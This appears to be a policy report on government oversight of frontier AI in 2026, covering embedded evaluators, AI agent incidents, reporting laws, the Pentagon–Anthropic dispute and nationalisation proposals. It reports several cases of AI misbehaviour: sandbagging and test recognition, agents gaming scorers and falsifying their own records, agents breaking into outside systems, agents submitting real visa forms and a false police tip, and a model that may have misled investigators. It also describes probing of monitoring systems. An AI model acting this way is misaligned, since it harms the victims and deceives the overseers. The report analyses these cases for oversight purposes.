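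More worryingly, a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this to reach customers sooner or to escape close monitoring. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports on Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, in which the company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect and treats sandbagging as a possibility to guard against.

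Anthropic's remedy is to make tests more realistic, for instance by basing scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company. A public evaluator cannot easily do the same, because the company owns the transcripts and the evaluator does not have them. The evaluator could write its own scenarios, but a model trained on large amounts of real work may be good at recognising them as imitations.

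Cheating also makes models hard to measure. When METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the model often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its estimate depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that METR could also barely measure Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because it had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

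### Evaluators inside the companies

Training records, monitoring logs and conversations with engineers can reveal problems that a model hides during a test. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment. Later that month the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as intended.

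Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. This access would cover much of what a government cannot see from outside, including the company's use of unreleased models in its own research.

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be about twenty times CAISI's annual budget each year. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

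The two companies also sell services together and have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

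METR is a more independent choice. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people, who have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

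Customer data, legally privileged papers and the model's architecture, or internal design, are off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic may still share details if the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic.

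Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a removal as long as it does not reveal the removed text. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

These terms came out of a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. Both companies had a legitimate concern, because facts about how a company trains a model can matter to the model's safety and also be very valuable to a competitor.

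Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it is completing contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

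The main objection, as the Associated Press points out, is that a company can narrow or end an evaluator's access. Doing so would attract suspicion, and the nonprofit METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its reports. But an evaluator also has reasons to stay on good terms with the company. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its working relationships with companies had influenced a pilot study of several developers. It had offered them a "silent exit" option, set a relatively high bar for contesting deletions and left out some unflattering claims.

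Even so, inside access has produced useful results. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI with similar success. A government tester who could only query the models could not have found these weaknesses, because they were in the companies' internal monitoring systems.

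METR has also criticised its host, Anthropic. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded in a May review that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review came about three months after the report, a long time when companies release new models every few months.

A similar disagreement followed in November, when METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. Days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi argues that Anthropic could not be so confident of this given METR's estimate. The estimate was for a different internal model of fairly similar ability. CAISI could read METR's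 report like anyone else, but only Anthropic decided whether its model had reached the threshold.

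## What governments learned from the AI agent incidents of 2026, and when

Public evaluators test the models that companies choose to submit. In 2026, governments also learned about frontier AI from accidents. AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into outside computer systems, and some sent government forms without being asked to. The dates show whether the developer, the victim or the state knew first.

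| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Victim or government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare data portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it itself | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached by 30 July) | 30 July |
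| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October |
| Anthropic: 20 US visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

Nearly all the dates in the third column come from the companies, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

### One detection and several searches

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is the only victim in the table known to have recognised an intrusion on its own. It announced the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August incident report.

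That discovery led OpenAI to search its older records, where it found the Medicare breach. Anthropic began a similar search because of OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The two victims it had reached by then had noticed nothing. When Anthropic extended the search to less serious cases, it found the police tip and the visa applications.

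A company can miss incidents even when it has all its own records. Anthropic overlooked a January 2026 break-in during its first review and disclosed it in September, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

Outsiders found a few cases, including some that UK AISI discovered in its own tests. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* ("Anthropic's AI model sent police a false tip in a murder case") reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a failed attempt on a US Education Department website by agents presumed to be linked to OpenAI. But nobody outside the companies can say how complete the record is. METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list drawn mostly from public documents, that companies may have failed to report or catch much more severe incidents.

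### The Medicare portal

An experimental OpenAI model was researching medical spending when it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal belonging to the government agency Services Australia. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any medical records. Its models had also accessed the websites of three other Australian public bodies, with less serious results.

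Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It wrote to Services Australia 29 days later, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

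On 15 September the agency's own testers confirmed the weakness. The agency then told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. The government was slow too, but OpenAI had taken 83 days after the breach to send the email.

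Services Australia could confirm the weakness itself, but at first it relied on OpenAI to learn what the model had taken. According to the email, the company's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this and called the incident "low impact", while staff were still checking the email against their logs. Ten days later OpenAI acknowledged that the model had retrieved credentials.

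Officials also had to plan around OpenAI's publicity, since both they and the company had some control over when Australians found out. On 18 September one of the minister's staff read in the news how quickly OpenAI intended to publish its incidents and asked whether it would publish this one. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

The Australian government then set up its own taskforce to review the incident and consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence. Government sources initially thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* ("Australia tightens control over AI after an OpenAI agent hacks a government portal").

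### What OpenAI let outside investigators see

The most detailed outside investigation took place at OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and at the company's invitation. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days there. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

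OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. The investigators also questioned nine researchers in some depth. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for their analysis.

The investigation was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice when the data proved incomplete. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after each return. An investigator with only the first batch of about 285 transcripts would have published a poorer account and might not have known it.

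The investigators could not query the unreleased model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They agreed not to examine some of the things a government would most want to know: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the agents had got into Hugging Face, and whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

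OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work and to say whether a deletion mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model, and the report marks the omission.

The evidence was also imperfect. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, although all the examples the team found were small tests. The team of three had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, analyse most of it. The model made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

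According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. OpenAI allowed the interviews but little of the rest.

The investigation nevertheless found a warning sign that outsiders could not have seen. On 4 July, a week before the attack, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal OpenAI system. The company investigated, paused several evaluations and approved a restart on 7 July. A government that knew about the outage might have asked whether OpenAI had solved the problem.

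Anthropic investigated its own three breaches with Irregular, the contractor whose test environments its models had been using. In July it was also discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and some access to the models.

### What the law required

The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model is five days.

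A serious incident under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. None of the 2026 incidents clearly fits this definition. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident anyway, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The other incidents are harder to bring under the European rules because the known government victims were in Australia and the United States.

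The Commission can also ask questions without waiting for an incident. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information about a general-purpose model, test the model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for failing to comply. These powers are much stronger than those of CAISI or UK AISI. But an official who has never heard of an abandoned training run is unlikely to ask about it. GovAI also points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require the lessons to be routinely shared with other developers.

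California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

The definition is a problem because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents come closest to this, because many of them tried to falsify their own records, but state officials said the incident fell below the threshold. The Medicare break-in and the visa form incident would presumably have fallen below it too.

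Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and the narrower law, thinks the narrower law was a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the vetoed bill originally also provided for outside audits.

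In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents and at least some of Anthropic's breaches. It would probably not cover a visa application, which a model can send without bypassing any security.

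New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have applied to any of these cases. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. But its definition of an incident closely follows California's, and the shorter deadline does not apply to events outside that definition.

Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An audit does not depend on the company deciding that something is worth reporting. But OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, so an auditor who sampled a few thousand would almost certainly have missed the Medicare breach. The auditor could more usefully have checked whether OpenAI was searching its records for such events.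 OpenAI started a broad search only after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The US federal government had no general requirement to report AI incidents when it became known that an AI model had submitted visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one. The State Department received 20 incomplete applications and processed none of them. News reports date the applications to between May and August 2026, although PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates most of them to August 2025.

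President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at its head. Anthropic briefed the Force on 9 October, after its own investigation and on the day it published its report. The Force replied the same day that companies must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional". PJ Media noted that the statement included no penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents.

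The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Hoefer reports that it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. Two days later Clayton said on television that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to send its recommendations to the President. At the start of December there was still no published rule on what companies must report or by when.

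On 16 October, CAISI and two security agencies published voluntary practices for AI developers, which are the best indication of what such a rule might cover. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definitions. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Unauthorised communication with outsiders can qualify, so the definition could cover the visa applications as well as the break-ins. The agencies also define near misses, which would probably include OpenAI's July outage if it did not already count as an incident.

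That is far broader than California's threshold, but a developer may ignore it. Actions that an outside attacker tricks an agent into taking also do not count as uninstructed, though a victim would want to know about them just as quickly.

The Justice Department may fill some of this gap, because prosecutors can compel evidence in ways that a public evaluator cannot. In November it announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases and act as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The founding memorandum, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it, focuses mainly on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, and much less on accidents in a developer's own tests.

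Australia's plans go further. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including one to consider requiring incidents to be reported within fixed periods, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. It also plans to create an AI safety regulator and will consider making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It expects to legislate in 2027.

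### How long a company should have to investigate

The companies disclosed most of these incidents without being ordered to. Two of Anthropic's victims would not otherwise have known that a model had been in their systems. Severe penalties could discourage companies from searching their records for incidents, because a company that doesn't search has nothing to report. Because of this risk, GovAI recommends trials of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.

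Early information is also unreliable. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". It had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete.

The Medicare email is poor evidence for waiting, however. OpenAI investigated for four weeks and still got the credentials wrong, while the portal stayed online. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia protect the portal and examine its own logs while OpenAI kept investigating. OpenAI later agreed that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September,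 but Marles said that Altman did not mention the matter.

Anthropic found the breaches it disclosed in July and contacted the victims within three days. It had fewer organisations to identify than OpenAI, but it also had to explain break-ins that the victims knew nothing about. It was slower to tell the Philadelphia police, who learned after nine days that a tip in a murder case was invented. The department's spam filter had caught the tip before any detective read it.

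If the Medicare breach had been reportable under each of the existing rules, and the deadline had run from 12 August, New York's 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, Europe's five-day rule by 17 August, and California's fifteen-day rule by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote its email. But only the Australian government could have taken the portal offline, and a report to Sacramento or Brussels would have helped that government only if officials there had passed it on.

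None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to record the breach. The company already had the evidence in its files but had not looked for it, and the only other record was in the logs of a statistics website that nobody in Canberra had reason to suspect. Monitoring agents while they run, as OpenAI now proposes that California require, could eliminate much of that delay.

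## Forcing a company to hand over its technology: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and proposals to nationalise

A government can use reporting rules to learn what a company's AI has done, but the company still holds the technology. The government could try to take it. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions. Anthropic went to court, so an unusual amount of the dispute is public. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that both sides largely accepted.

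### The contract and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

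The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

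Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The supply chain label shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, and the Pentagon normally applies it to firms tied to foreign adversaries. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because using the act would have meant treating a company the Pentagon was threatening to label a risk as essential to national security.

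Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Formal notices followed in early March under two procurement laws.

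The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had spent a year helping Anthropic recognise dangerous nuclear conversations, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used the company's AI. But the government still wanted the technology. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software.

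### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no hearing beforehand and had gone beyond what procurement law allows. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

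The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

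The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law in Lin's case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The law in the Washington case includes the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company can be a risk without having a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that only its conduct counted.

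On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the full court could grant. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

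Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Claude, and in September it expected to have moved all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Michael said on television on 20 November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon therefore solved most of its immediate problem by buying from Anthropic's competitors, in about the six months Trump had allowed.

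### The case for each side

The Pentagon's first argument is that voters elect a President to command the armed forces within the law, and nobody elected Anthropic. It also argues that commanders have to know a system will do what they order. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming attack might not have time to call.

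The military also cannot fully inspect what it buys. Engineers cannot patch Claude as they would ordinary software, so each improvement arrives as a newly trained model whose behaviour the developer could have changed. During the appeal, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses while the military depends on it.

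Anthropic argued that it knew its product's weaknesses better than the customer did. Amodei told Michael that the limits were based on how the models behaved in training and tests, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to learn far more about Americans than lawmakers anticipated when they wrote existing law. Anthropic had stated both limits openly, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the law did not cover a supplier that was "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

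One of the two limits is a stronger example of private expertise than the other. A developer may well have the best evidence on whether its model can tell a soldier from a farmer, but it has no such advantage in deciding how much surveillance a democracy should permit. That is a question for Congress and the courts.

The Pentagon could also check the claim about reliability, because it and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why this testing would miss a hidden bias. But tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so the government's worry about future models had some basis.

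The judges also stressed different kinds of restriction. Lin noted that the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract, while the majority in Washington relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Both kinds exist. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem, which changing a contract would not have solved.

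### What the Defense Production Act can order

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided how far the government's powers under it extend over an AI company. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the President to make a company accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before anyone else's. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

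The act also allows the government to demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The act originally allowed the government to requisition property as well, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

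A government that used the act against a frontier developer could ask for several things, and its legal position would differ for each.

| Demand | The government's argument | The company's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The existing model without usage limits | The company already sells this product and only the terms would change | The limits are part of its normal terms of sale |
| A permanent copy of the weights | The act covers products and related technical information | An order for a product does not transfer the asset behind it |
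| A retrained model that refuses less | The act covers services as well as goods | The company does not offer this product, and the state cannot dictate what its model expresses |
| The work of particular engineers | The company must assign enough staff to fill the order | The act excludes employment contracts, and staff can resign |

The government's case is strongest for the first demand, but the Commerce Department's rules still let a supplier reject an order if the customer will not meet the supplier's regular terms or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without limits was a different product. The government could have answered that a company should not be able to avoid the act by writing restrictions into its standard contract.

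Retraining is harder to compel because the government would be asking for new work that outsiders find difficult to judge. When Trump used the act in 2020 to have General Motors make ventilators, the company was already working with a ventilator company, and anyone could count the finished machines and check that they worked. An unwilling AI team could deliver a model that passed the Pentagon's tests but was worse than the one it could have built. Officials might never find out, since only the team would know what it hadn't tried.

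### What the state would get by taking over a company

Outright seizure would need a clearer legal basis. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. While the seizure lasted, the government asked the companies' own presidents to keep running the mills.

Congress could pass a law to take over an AI developer, but the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also promised compensation, but hardly any private nuclear industry existed then. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the largest ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude"). Published estimates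 of its value that week ranged from about $1.3 trillion to almost $2 trillion.

For that price the government would acquire mainly leases on computing hardware, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. To own the data centres, it would also have to take over parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle.

A model's weights are easy to copy, and a government with enough compute could run them the same day. But a finished model does not improve by itself, and competitors would overtake it within months. Training records and code would reveal much that public evaluators cannot see today, but a new team would need people who could interpret them to continue the work. A seizure would therefore be more useful for inspecting a model or stopping its release than for building the next one.

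### Control without ownership

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, expects the American government to avoid a full takeover of AI developers and instead tighten its control over them as its security concerns grow. It calls this "soft nationalisation". Officials might first monitor a developer's operations, then restrict its choice of customers or its use of compute, and later buy shares or take part in management. Convergence Analysis offers this as a forecast and does not recommend any of the controls.

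The Cairo Review describes a similar path in stages. The government first demands reports and evaluations, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and then brings developers into classified military work. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. The Trump administration already used some of this control in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, reportedly after Amazon's cloud division warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited.

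The advantage of soft nationalisation is that the team stays in place. The company keeps paying its researchers and training new models, while the government gets a say over what technology leaves it. Government shareholding, in which Trump has also shown an interest, would bring money and perhaps voting rights, but an official on the board would still need someone to explain the technical choices. Staff who dislike the controls can also leave. Convergence Analysis's list of possible controls includes requirements on key personnel, which at the extreme could oblige them to work for the government. An American court would probably resist that, since the Constitution bans involuntary servitude.

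### Turning failed developers into public agencies

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalise only companies that investors had abandoned. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are almost as good. The companies might therefore collapse even though the public finds their products useful.

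The plan would split each failed company in two. A public body similar to a national laboratory would develop the models under congressional supervision. The data centres would become locally or regionally owned utilities with strictly regulated prices. The public would gain models that are not funded by advertising and are trained only on licensed data, and there would be less duplication between rival training runs.

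If the government waited for a collapse before nationalising the company, the company would be cheap. Researchers would also have fewer well-paid jobs to go to, which would solve part of the staffing problem. Schneier and Sanders are not worried about losing some researchers. They want to align pay with the civil service, and they write that anyone dissatisfied can "go elsewhere" if the remaining private companies still pay more.

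But Google and Meta can pay AI researchers from their other businesses, so both might still be hiring after a crash that ruined OpenAI. The proposal on pay also conflicts with the comparison to national laboratories, most of which are not bound by the civil service scale. A public agency with civil service pay could take over everything OpenAI owned and still lose the people who knew which experiments to run next. In any case, investors had not rejected Anthropic by November 2026. Its shares fell sharply after their first day of trading but were still above the offer price the next morning.

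### One central project

The most far-reaching option is a single government project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the American government would eventually bring frontier AI research together in something like the Manhattan Project. Such a project could put the best researchers, the largest computers and the most dangerous model weights under the same security. Its managers could delay a model for safety reasons without worrying that a domestic competitor would release one first.

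The project would need the companies' researchers more than their property, because it would start by trying to overtake the models those researchers had just built. If private development remained legal, researchers who disliked the project could join or found a competitor. The government could prevent this by reserving frontier training for itself, much as the Atomic Energy Act left weapons designers with no other lawful employer.

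Such a monopoly would do far more harm in AI than the monopoly on atomic energy did after 1946. Hospitals, banks and software companies already use frontier models, while no one outside the government had a use for a plutonium bomb. Researchers could also move to a developer abroad. Rival American companies now expose one another's weaknesses, but a single team would have no rival unless the government set up a second laboratory, as it did with Livermore.

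### Whether the researchers would stay

No government has taken over a frontier developer, so the evidence on whether its team would stay together afterwards is indirect. The nuclear laboratories are the most encouraging case. Most of the staff stayed when a new operator took over Los Alamos in 2006, and Sandia continued its work after AT&T stopped running it in 1993. In both cases, though, the staff kept the same customer, the same buildings and much the same task, and few outside employers wanted their skills.

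OpenAI came closer to a test in November 2023, when its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board reinstated him within days. The employees did not leave, and many stood to lose money if the company fell apart. But the episode suggests that an AI team can move as a group, and that whoever formally controls the company may have to give way.

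Governments might expect more loyalty in an emergency. During the Second World War, physicists moved to Los Alamos for modest pay and accepted censorship of their letters, and companies pooled their know-how to make synthetic rubber and penicillin. Anthropic had willingly supplied Claude for classified work and objected to two uses, so its dispute with the Pentagon does not show that AI researchers would refuse to help in an emergency.

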